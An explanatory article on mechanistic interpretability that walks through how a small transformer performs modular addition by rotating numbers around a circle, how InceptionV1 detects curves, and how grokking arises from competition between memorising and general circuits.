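# Compact algorithms recovered from trained neural networks: Fourier modular addition, rotated curve detectors and recurring features

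## What it means to recover an algorithm from a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose details no person writes. An engineer chooses its general layout, and an automatic training procedure gradually adjusts a long list of numbers until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. The network may then sort photographs or do arithmetic almost without error, but its makers still have no readable account of how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out such an account. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, and adds that most research so far covers only fragments of that goal. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back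 into source code.

Researchers have recovered more than fragments of an algorithm from a few networks, or parts of networks. Small networks trained on modular addition (adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus) can do the sum by rotating around a circle. InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves with ten rotated copies of one small mechanism. Vision networks that other people trained separately also have detectors for some of the things InceptionV1 detects, including curves. Without such recurrence, a mechanism found in one network might be peculiar to that network.

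### The parts of a network

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the total through a simple function. In InceptionV1 and in the best-studied addition network, that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when the inputs are 1 and 3. This output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as inputs. Without the bend in ReLU, or something like it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication by one table of weights. In an image network, the same weights apply at every position, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights,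 five by five for example, with one weight for each relative position.

A network that works on symbols first turns each symbol into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network for addition modulo 113 in which each number from 0 to 112 has an embedding of 128 entries. Training sets these entries along with the other weights. They start out random, so the embedding of 47 is no more likely to be close to that of 48 than to that of 3, and the network has to learn any order among the numbers from the training examples.

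This network is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in its input, which here has three positions: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. Neurons act on one position at a time, so the network uses attention to bring the two numbers together. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head computes how relevant every position is to the current one, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues describe moving information as the fundamental action of a head, and they point out that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies. In the addition network, four heads gather information about the two numbers at the equals sign, where a layer of 512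 neurons processes the combined result.

The last table of weights converts the result into logits, one score for each possible answer. The addition network has 113 logits and predicts the answer with the highest one. Training lowers the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answers. Equal scores for all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7 (the natural logarithm of 113), and complete certainty in the right answer would give zero.

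### Features, circuits and the claims of "Zoom In"

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020 while they worked at OpenAI. It opened a series in the online journal Distill on InceptionV1, a network with around 10,000 neurons. Distill described the plan as going through the network neuron by neuron, and told readers to treat the results as early exploratory research.

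A feature, in this vocabulary, is a property of the input that a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, represents. A neuron in InceptionV1 that fires on curved edges of one orientation represents such a feature. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation, such as a group of early, crude curve detectors, the better curve detector in a later layer, and the grids of weights between them. Olah and colleagues built three claims on these terms:

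1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the claim of universality.

In the essay, Olah and colleagues call their claims "deliberately speculative" and model them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists kept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it worth stating a strong version of what they believed, even at the risk of a similar mistake.

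The support for the three claims was uneven from the start. For features and circuits, the essay gives worked examples from InceptionV1. For universality, it gives evidence it calls anecdotal, a couple of low-level features that appeared in several vision networks. According to the essay, circuits research would survive if universality failed, but it would become a different kind of research. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features to consult for each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few especially important networks and start again whenever those changed.

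The first claim has since faced the most difficulty, partly because of evidence in the essay itself. One neuron in InceptionV1 is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things: cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections and can't be interpreted as any one of them. Treating features as directions was supposed to help, since a feature that no single neuron represents may still correspond to a combination of neurons. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field still lacks a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and that later work has refuted the assumption that every feature takes up just one dimension; a position on a circle, for example, needs two. *Causality is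 Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" to mean neurons, directions and components of circuits, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

This problem is less serious for the addition networks and the curve detectors than for many other networks. The candidate features in the addition networks have explicit formulas, and the curve detectors are individual neurons. The problem is worse in networks where neither is true.

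### When a description counts as compact

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, so a lookup table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. A short rule gives the same answers: add the two numbers, and if the total is 113 or more, subtract 113. The complete table and the rule are equally accurate, but if some entries are missing from the table, the remaining entries don't determine them, whereas the rule still covers every pair.

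Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. A network that had only memorised its training examples would have had to guess on the nearly 9,000 remaining sums, but theirs eventually got almost all of them right. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use this result to argue against the view that language models are giant lookup tables of memorised inputs and outputs. The result shows that a transformer can learn a general rule, but a one-layer network trained on one kind of sum cannot show whether a large language model has learned one for any particular task.

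Test accuracy also doesn't show which method a network uses. The schoolroom rule correctly predicts the network's answers, but it doesn't predict what any of the 512 neurons should do, and a network could reach the same answers in many ways. The complete list of weights, at the other extreme, determines every output and activation exactly. It contains about 227,000 numbers, calculated from the layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues give. Millière and Buckner argue that a full mathematical description of this sort, taken alone, explains nothing about why a network behaves as it does.

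A compact description of a network is much shorter than the list of its weights but still predicts what the network does, including on inputs that weren't used to find the description. It must also predict the network's internal activations and the effects of changing them. Otherwise the ordinary rule for modular addition would qualify, even though it predicts only the outputs. For the addition network, the proposed description consists of a few lines of trigonometry and five frequencies.

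How thoroughly researchers can check such a description depends on the task. They can run all 12,769 inputs for modular addition, but they can test curve detectors on only some of the possible images. Olah and colleagues concede that their tests do not rule out some other, rare stimulus that also makes the curve detectors fire.

### Four kinds of evidence

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions. They complain that researchers have commonly skipped validation and treated hypotheses as conclusions. They list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and cases where different methods gave different explanations of the same behaviour. Some familiar tests are also too weak to show how a network works. For example, collecting the images that make a neuron fire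 helps to establish what the neuron detects, but not how the network computes its answer. There are four kinds of evidence about the mechanism itself.

The most direct evidence is structure that a person can read from the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares a trained network to code in which every variable has a name but the expression that defines it is missing. Filling in the expressions requires reading the weights, which make sense only to someone who already knows what the neurons at both ends detect. With that knowledge, the weights can be surprisingly easy to read. For example, Olah and colleagues found positive weights arranged along a curve between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation. This kind of evidence has the advantage of not depending on a choice of test images, but it relies on a person's ability to recognize patterns.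 The same circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

Researchers can also fit formulas to activations. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, the share of the variation in a quantity that a proposed formula reproduces. One squares the formula's errors and adds them up, divides by the total squared variation of the quantity around its average, and subtracts the result from one:

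fraction of variance explained = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

The addition network produces about 1.4 million logits over all inputs (113 for each of 12,769 pairs). Nanda and colleagues reproduced 95% of their variation with a sum of five cosine terms, each with one fitted coefficient. The remaining 5% could be noise or could come from a second mechanism, and the score can't be used to tell which. Fits to activations deeper inside a network raise another doubt, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. Millière and Buckner compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

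Ablation means removing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it, for instance by setting one neuron's activation to zero and running the network again. If performance collapses without the proposed part, the network needs that part, though it may need others too. The test is much stronger if researchers also remove everything except the proposed part, because performance that survives shows that the part is enough. Nanda and colleagues picked out ten directions in the space of their 512 neurons' activations. Removing those ten raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same score. Removing everything else halved the loss, so the discarded activity had been slightly harming performance.

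Results this clean are unusual. Millière and Buckner note that when many features share the same neurons, damaging one neuron disturbs several functions at once, which makes it hard to attribute the effects. Sharkey and colleagues add that perturbing a network can push it outside its training conditions, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the part being studied.

The remaining test is to rebuild the mechanism by hand. A researcher sets the weights of a new network from the description alone and compares its behaviour with the original's. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for curve detection in *Curve Circuits*, and their artificial neurons approximated those of InceptionV1 across a range of curve radii and orientations. A description with a missing step is unlikely to pass, because it produces a detector that does not work. Success still shows only that the described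 algorithm can perform the task. The original network might perform it differently, and ruling that out requires examining the original's weights and ablating its parts.

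## The Fourier algorithm for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, with no trigonometry built into its design. They gave it the numbers as arbitrary symbols and went through the training set, 30% of the possible pairs, 40,000 times. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so large weights survive only where they lower the loss enough to offset the shrinking. The trained network's loss on unseen pairs was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

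The method they found in its weights places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. They named it Fourier multiplication. Later papers mostly call it the Clock, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

### Adding by rotation

On a clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The hand starts again after passing the top, so there is no need to subtract 12. A clock with 113 marks does the same for addition modulo 113. If each number a sits a/113 of a full turn from the top, then turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b leads to the mark for the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

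The marks don't need to be in the usual order. Suppose each step from one number to the next moves the hand k marks instead of one. With k = 14, the number 1 sits at mark 14, the number 2 at mark 28, and the number 8 at mark 112, right beside 0. Adding 113 still moves the hand a whole number of turns (14 of them), so the wrap-around still works. The number k is the frequency, and the angle per step, in radians, is

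w_k = 2πk / 113

Frequencies k and 113 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions, which leaves 56 different ones to choose from.

The network represents a position on the circle by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The algorithm then has four steps.

1. For a few frequencies k, turn each input into its two coordinates on the circle: the cosine and sine of the angle w_k a for the first number, and of the angle w_k b for the second.

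2. Combine products of these values to get the coordinates of the sum. If φ stands for the angle w_k a and ψ for the angle w_k b, the sum sits at the angle φ + ψ, and its coordinates are:

   cos(φ + ψ) = cos φ cos ψ − sin φ sin ψ

   sin(φ + ψ) = sin φ cos ψ + cos φ sin ψ

3. For each possible answer c, from 0 to 112, turn back by the angle for c:

   cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

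4. Add up the results for the different frequencies, each with some coefficient α_k, to get the logit for c:

   logit(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

If c is the right answer, turning the hand back by c's angle returns it to the top, where the cosine is 1, its maximum. Any wrong answer leaves the hand away from the top and gets a lower score.

Only the second step is difficult for a neural network. The network doesn't have to calculate the cosines in the first step, because the embedding is a table with a separate row for each number, and training can set a column of that table to any 113 values. In the third step, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers for each answer, so they can serve as weights, and the third and fourth steps together amount to one table of weights. The second step is difficult because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which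 no weighted sum can do.

### 5 + 4 modulo 7

A smaller modulus makes it possible to do the whole calculation by hand. Modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. With frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their coordinates, to three decimal places, are:

- for 5: cosine −0.223, sine −0.975
- for 4: cosine −0.901, sine −0.434

The second step of the algorithm gives the coordinates of the sum:

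cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

This is the point for the number 2, two steps round the circle at 102.9°. The third step scores each answer c by taking the dot product of its point with this one. For c = 1, whose coordinates are 0.623 and 0.782, the score is (−0.223)(0.623) + (0.975)(0.782) = 0.623. For c = 2, it is (−0.223)² + (0.975)² = 1.

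There are three different frequencies for modulus 7, and the same calculation with the other two completes the following table.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
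| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

At each frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.623. But which wrong answers are closest depends on the frequency. At frequency 1 they are 1 and 3, which have the lowest scores at frequency 3. Adding the scores across frequencies gives the right answer 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

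With 113 marks on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. The right answer scores 1, and the wrong answers 3.2° to either side score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. The difference is only about 0.0015. Choosing another frequency changes which two wrong answers are next to the right one but leaves the difference the same, because 113 is prime and so every frequency uses all 113 marks.

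Frequency 14 gives the numbers 8 above and 8 below the right answer a score of 0.998, almost the same as the 1 it gives the right answer. Nanda and colleagues show how other frequencies correct for this. Frequency 35 gives those two numbers −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule them out. At a distance of 16, frequencies 14 and 35 both give high scores, 0.994 and 0.961, but a third frequency, 52, gives −0.65 and lowers the total (the paper's appendix has −0.56, apparently with two digits swapped). With equal coefficients, the network's five frequencies add up to 5 at the right answer and at most 2.59 anywhere else.

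The size of the gap matters because an answer whose logit is lower than the correct answer's by g gets e^(−g) times its probability. To reach a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the logits of the best wrong answers have to be about 16 lower. A single cosine would need a coefficient of more than 10,000 to turn a gap of 0.0015 into 16, whereas five equally weighted cosines need about 7 each. Large coefficients require large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* that a smaller network, which adds modulo 67, uses several frequencies because this lowers the loss without larger weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the way two-layer networks combine frequencies as a majority vote.

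By this reasoning, more frequencies should be even better. All 56 with equal coefficients would give 56 at the right answer and −0.5 everywhere else, the same pattern as in the table for modulus 7. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem to this effect, from earlier work by Morwani and colleagues, for two-layer networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. If such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons for modulus p and makes the margin between right and wrong answers as large as possible, then each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has enough neurons (512, against a minimum of 448), but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses ReLU and attention. Training left it with only five frequencies.

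### Reading the algorithm from the weights

Nanda and colleagues used the discrete Fourier transform to find the frequencies. Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant, 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves, and the transform calculates how much of each the list contains. It turns 113 numbers into 113 others without adding or losing information. A list with no particular pattern contains some of every frequency, so a list that consists almost entirely of a few frequencies is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

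Each of the 128 columns of the embedding table is such a list, with one value for each number from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues transformed all of them and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had more than a negligible share. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues called the key frequencies. The purpose of the sixth is unclear. Waves of the key frequencies also appear in later parts of the network. One head's attention to the first number rises and falls with frequency 35, and the first neuron's activation with frequency 42. The logits, as functions of a and b, could contain any of 12,769 products of waves, but only 20 are of significant size, four for each key frequency.

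Nanda and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It shows that waves appear throughout the network, but not that the network uses them to add. To test whether it does, they examined the weights between the neurons and the logits. These weights form two matrices with no ReLU between them, so they multiply into a single 113 × 512 matrix. The analysis ignores a second path, which carries the attention layer's result around the neurons directly to the output. Cutting this path leaves the accuracy unchanged and raises the loss nearly fourfold, to about 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is still tiny.

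Each column of the combined table contains the weights from one neuron to all 113 answers. If the network follows the algorithm, these weights should be combinations of the waves cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) from the third step. The weights match this prediction, since the cosine and sine waves of the five key frequencies alone reproduce the table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size (measured by the square root of the summed squares). This approximation replaces the table's 57,856 entries with ten known waves and, for each wave, a list of 512 numbers for how strongly each neuron contributes to it. Each list is a direction in the space of neuron activations.

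The third step of the algorithm makes a definite prediction about these ten directions. The direction that goes with cos(w₁₄c) in the output weights should carry cos(w₁₄(a + b)), the direction that goes with sin(w₁₄c) should carry sin(w₁₄(a + b)), and so on. Nanda and colleagues tested this by adding up the neurons' activations along each direction, for all pairs of inputs, and transforming the result. For the cosine direction at frequency 14 they got

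44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b)

plus small remainders. This is the addition formula for the cosine, multiplied by about 44. The single term 44.1 cos(w₁₄(a + b)) explains 93.2% of the variance. The other frequencies fit somewhat better:

| Key frequency | Coefficient of cos · cos | Coefficient of sin · sin | Variance explained, cosine direction | Variance explained, sine direction |
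|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The two coefficients in each row of the table are nearly equal in size and have opposite signs. A network could contain waves in a and b without this pattern, but their combination would then not depend on a + b alone. The two coefficients match even more closely in the sine directions, but that match is weaker evidence, because any function that treats a and b alike must give equal coefficients to the two products in the sine formula, sin(w_k a) cos(w_k b) and cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b). Symmetry does not force the coefficients of cos · cos and sin · sin to match in size, so the network must have learned that.

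### Replacing and removing parts

Given the ten directions, the formula in the fourth step predicts the logits, accounting for 95% of their variance. To test whether the other 5% matters, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's values and measured the loss on unseen pairs again. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

An improvement this small has no practical value, because the network was already almost perfectly certain of the right answers, but it shows that whatever the formula misses was not helping on new pairs. If the remaining 5% contained a second useful method for addition, the loss should have gone up. It more likely consists of remnants of memorised training examples, which would not help with sums outside the training set.

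Ablations support this. Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the others did no harm. Removing all five reduced performance to the level of chance. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

These tests establish that the output contains waves in a + b. They are weaker evidence of how the network computes those waves, because a different circuit might produce the same waves and pass the same tests. Finding the algorithm's second step, where the products appear, requires looking earlier in the network.

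### Where the products come from

One source is attention. Let A be the share of a head's attention that goes to the first number. The rest, 1 − A, goes to the second number. (The equals sign gets between 0.1% and 0.4% on average, and the network performs just as well without it.) If V(a) is the information that the head copies from a number a, its output is

A · V(a) + (1 − A) · V(b)

In most descriptions of attention, A is simply a measure of relevance. Here it depends on the two numbers in an unusually regular way. Nanda and colleagues found that in each of the four heads A is close to 0.5 + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave with a single frequency. This fits between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance. Putting it into the formula for the output gives

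½ [V(a) + V(b)] + [g(a) − g(b)] · [V(a) − V(b)]

Multiplying out the second part produces the terms −g(a)V(b) and −g(b)V(a). If V is also made of waves, these terms are products of a wave in a and a wave in b, as the addition formulas require.

Two of the heads work this way, with g and V both at frequency 35 in one and both at frequency 52 in the other. The other two heads have attention waves of frequency 42 with opposite signs, and they copy almost the same information. Their products therefore cancel when the network adds their outputs, leaving only V(a) + V(b), which contains all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these two heads serve to amplify the embedding, which weight decay keeps small.

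So attention supplies products at only two of the five frequencies. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the ReLU neurons, and here the analysis describes more than it explains. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a degree-two polynomial in the waves of one key frequency, which is a weighted sum of a constant, the cosine and sine waves in a, the same two waves in b, and products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For 433 of the 512 neurons, this polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons also fall into groups by frequency. The group for frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons, and their weights to the logits contain almost nothing but the cosine and sine waves of that frequency.

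Replacing all 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of each polynomial that form cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), the loss fell by 77%, to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. The neurons therefore contain the products, and the logits depend on them. But a polynomial fitted to a neuron's activations over all 12,769 pairs doesn't explain how max(0, x), a function with two straight pieces, can multiply. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, arguing that the original work found the features that enter and leave the ReLU layer but left the layer itself a black box.

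It is easier to see how multiplication could arise if the neurons squared their inputs. The square of x + y contains the product 2xy. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied two-layer networks with squaring neurons and gave an explicit formula for weights that solve the task. Pearce and colleagues go through a similar construction. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa − θ) + cos(wb − θ), where θ is an angle that differs from neuron to neuron. By a standard identity, this equals

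2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 − θ)

and its square is

2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a + b) − 2θ)]

A wave in a + b has appeared, with twice the neuron's angle. If at least five neurons have their angles spread evenly around the circle, and each one connects to answer c with the weight cos(wc − 2θ), then the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds the neurons up. What remains is a positive multiple of

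cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor varies with the inputs, but it is the same for every c, so the right answer still gets the highest score.

A ReLU only approximates squaring. The function max(0, x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. The x term is linear and makes no products, but |x| is V-shaped and roughly resembles the parabola x². Pearce and colleagues found that this approximation can be good enough. They gave a network the positions of the numbers on a circle in advance, and it learned to add modulo 67 with perfect accuracy using five ReLU neurons. Its output weights went around the circle twice as fast as its input weights, as the doubled angle in the squaring construction requires. They then saw the same arrangement, this time at the four frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26, in a network of 24 neurons that had started from random weights and learned its own embedding.

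None of this is a derivation for the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, where attention does part of the multiplication. Yip and colleagues later worked out the ReLU layer in detail for networks with fixed attention, which use a related circuit nicknamed the Pizza. They interpreted the layer as performing a form of numerical integration.

Smooth waves may also be an idealisation in some networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that ReLU networks without attention learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values instead of curving up and down. A square wave is the sum of a main sine wave and weaker ones at multiples of its frequency. The main waves in these networks still satisfy the relation that the addition formulas require, in which the phase (the starting angle) of the output wave equals the sum of the phases of the two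 input waves. Describing the weights as pure sines and cosines preserves this relation but omits the jumps.

### Other training runs

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. All four used the algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each, and no two had the same set. One had 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another had 40, 44 and 53. The fits along the corresponding directions explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 that a network would get by giving every answer the same score. Removing everything else lowered the loss in all four. The starting weights therefore seem to affect which frequencies a network uses but not how it uses them.

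They also changed the amount of training data, the number of layers and the modulus (to 53 and 109). Every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm, but the formula for the logits did not always fit as well as in the original. It explained between 84% and 92% of the variance in two-layer transformers. In a one-layer network trained on 80% of the pairs, the formula had two key frequencies and explained only 64%, even though the network's loss on unseen pairs was still below 10⁻⁶. It is fair to call this network another case of the same algorithm based on its neurons, where the fits along the key directions averaged 94%, but the formula leaves more than a third of the variation in its logits unexplained.

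The least tidy results came from networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. These networks had between five and nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated in a few frequencies. When dropout switched off a fifth of the neurons at a time, the formula explained 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training, and that dropout also forces them to keep redundant copies of what they compute.

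*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the test for cosines and sines of a + b in the neurons to a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The inputs were images representing numbers. In the simplest version of the task, where each number had one fixed image, the model turned the images into periodic features and combined these using the same trigonometric identities.

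## How training arrives at the Fourier solution

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed seemed to learn addition suddenly. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Thousands more epochs (passes through the training set) appeared to change nothing. Then, after around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Power, Burda and colleagues reported in 2022 that when they trained two-layer transformers on several small algorithmic tasks, test accuracy often rose sharply long after training accuracy had reached 100%. They called this grokking. The delay is puzzling because training uses only the training examples, and the network already answers those correctly.

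### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Test accuracy can't show whether a general method develops gradually during the delay or arises by chance at the end. So Nanda and colleagues saved the network at many points in training and looked for traces of the algorithm they had found in the fully trained network. They wrote the logits at each point as a sum of waves in a and b, and calculated two losses from them.

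Restricted loss is the loss measured after discarding everything except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. If it is low, the Fourier part of the network can do the task by itself.

To calculate excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues did the opposite. They removed the key frequencies, kept the rest and measured the loss on the training pairs only. Memorised answers follow no particular frequency, so they should be spread thinly over all frequencies, and removing a few should hardly affect them. A high excluded loss therefore means the network relies on the Fourier algorithm even for pairs it had once memorised.

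| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

In the middle phase, the network gradually changes how it computes its answers for the training pairs, although its training and test losses barely move. The sum of its squared weights falls during this phase and then more sharply during cleanup.

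Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps during cleanup because the network adds together the logits from the two methods. For an unseen pair, the Fourier part favours the right answer, but the memorised part still adds logits unrelated to that pair, which may strongly favour a wrong one. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so it stays low until the Fourier part outweighs the memorised part. To check this, Nanda and colleagues measured accuracy using the key frequencies alone, and it rose before the network's actual accuracy did. The coefficients of the five cosine terms also grew smoothly over training.

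The four repeat runs went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The two losses don't predict when the jump will come, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory that would. Calculating the losses also requires knowing the key frequencies, which came from the finished network. A variant avoids this by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest loss, and gives broadly similar curves.

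### Why the memorised answers lose

Both methods fit the training pairs, so something other than training accuracy must favour the general one, and in these runs it was weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues switched weight decay off, the network never grokked and its excluded loss never rose. Dropout worked in place of weight decay. All three runs grokked when it switched off a fifth of the neurons at a time, and so did all three when it switched off half. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights never produced grokking. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay and dropout both favour spreading computation over many neurons, which the Fourier algorithm requires, whereas the absolute-value penalty concentrates it in a few.

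*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general explanation. Even after a circuit gets every training example right, larger logits lower the loss by raising the probability of the correct answers. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other reduces the sum of the loss and the weight penalty. If the more efficient circuit is also the one that generalises, test accuracy improves as a by-product.

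For generalisation to be delayed, the general circuit must be slower to learn than memorisation as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all examples and the other correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent could only adjust how strongly each table contributed to the answer. When the general table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when the two tables strengthened at the same speed, test loss fell immediately. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that they hold in a real network, which has to build its circuits from scratch.

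The evidence from real networks comes from varying the size of the training set. The memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit already covers new examples and should stay equally efficient. At some critical size, the two circuits should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues report confirming two predictions based on this reasoning. When they continued training a grokked network on a set well below the critical size, it lost its test accuracy, which they call ungrokking. A network trained on a set near the critical size made a late jump to only 83% test accuracy, apparently because it ended with a mixture of both circuits. Ungrokking is particularly good evidence because it would not be expected if the network simply discovered the right method and kept it.

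The earlier experiments by Nanda and colleagues mostly agree with this account. For addition modulo 113, networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs and generalised straight away with 60% or more. With 10% or 20%, they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. On five-digit addition, a network trained on fresh examples at every step had no gap between training and test loss, but one trained on only 700 examples grokked.

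One of their results fits the theory less well. Networks trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 53 never generalised at the original weight decay, but did when it was five times stronger. Nanda and colleagues suggest that there is so little to memorise at this modulus that only strong weight decay favours the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues, however, weight decay should affect how long grokking takes but not which circuit the network ends up using. The networks with weaker weight decay may just have needed more time, and a much longer run could settle this.

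Weight decay may not be necessary either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* points out that Gromov found periodic weights in ReLU networks he trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Others have seen grokking without weight decay when the loss spikes suddenly during training. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these spikes favour simpler solutions, as weight decay does, but many of their own networks grokked without any spikes.

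### Why the general solution consists of waves

Efficiency explains why a general method can displace memorised answers, but the argument would apply to any method that works on all pairs, not only rotation around a circle. Morwani and colleagues give a reason for waves in particular. They proved that, for weights of a given size, the largest margin comes from single-frequency neurons that together cover every frequency.

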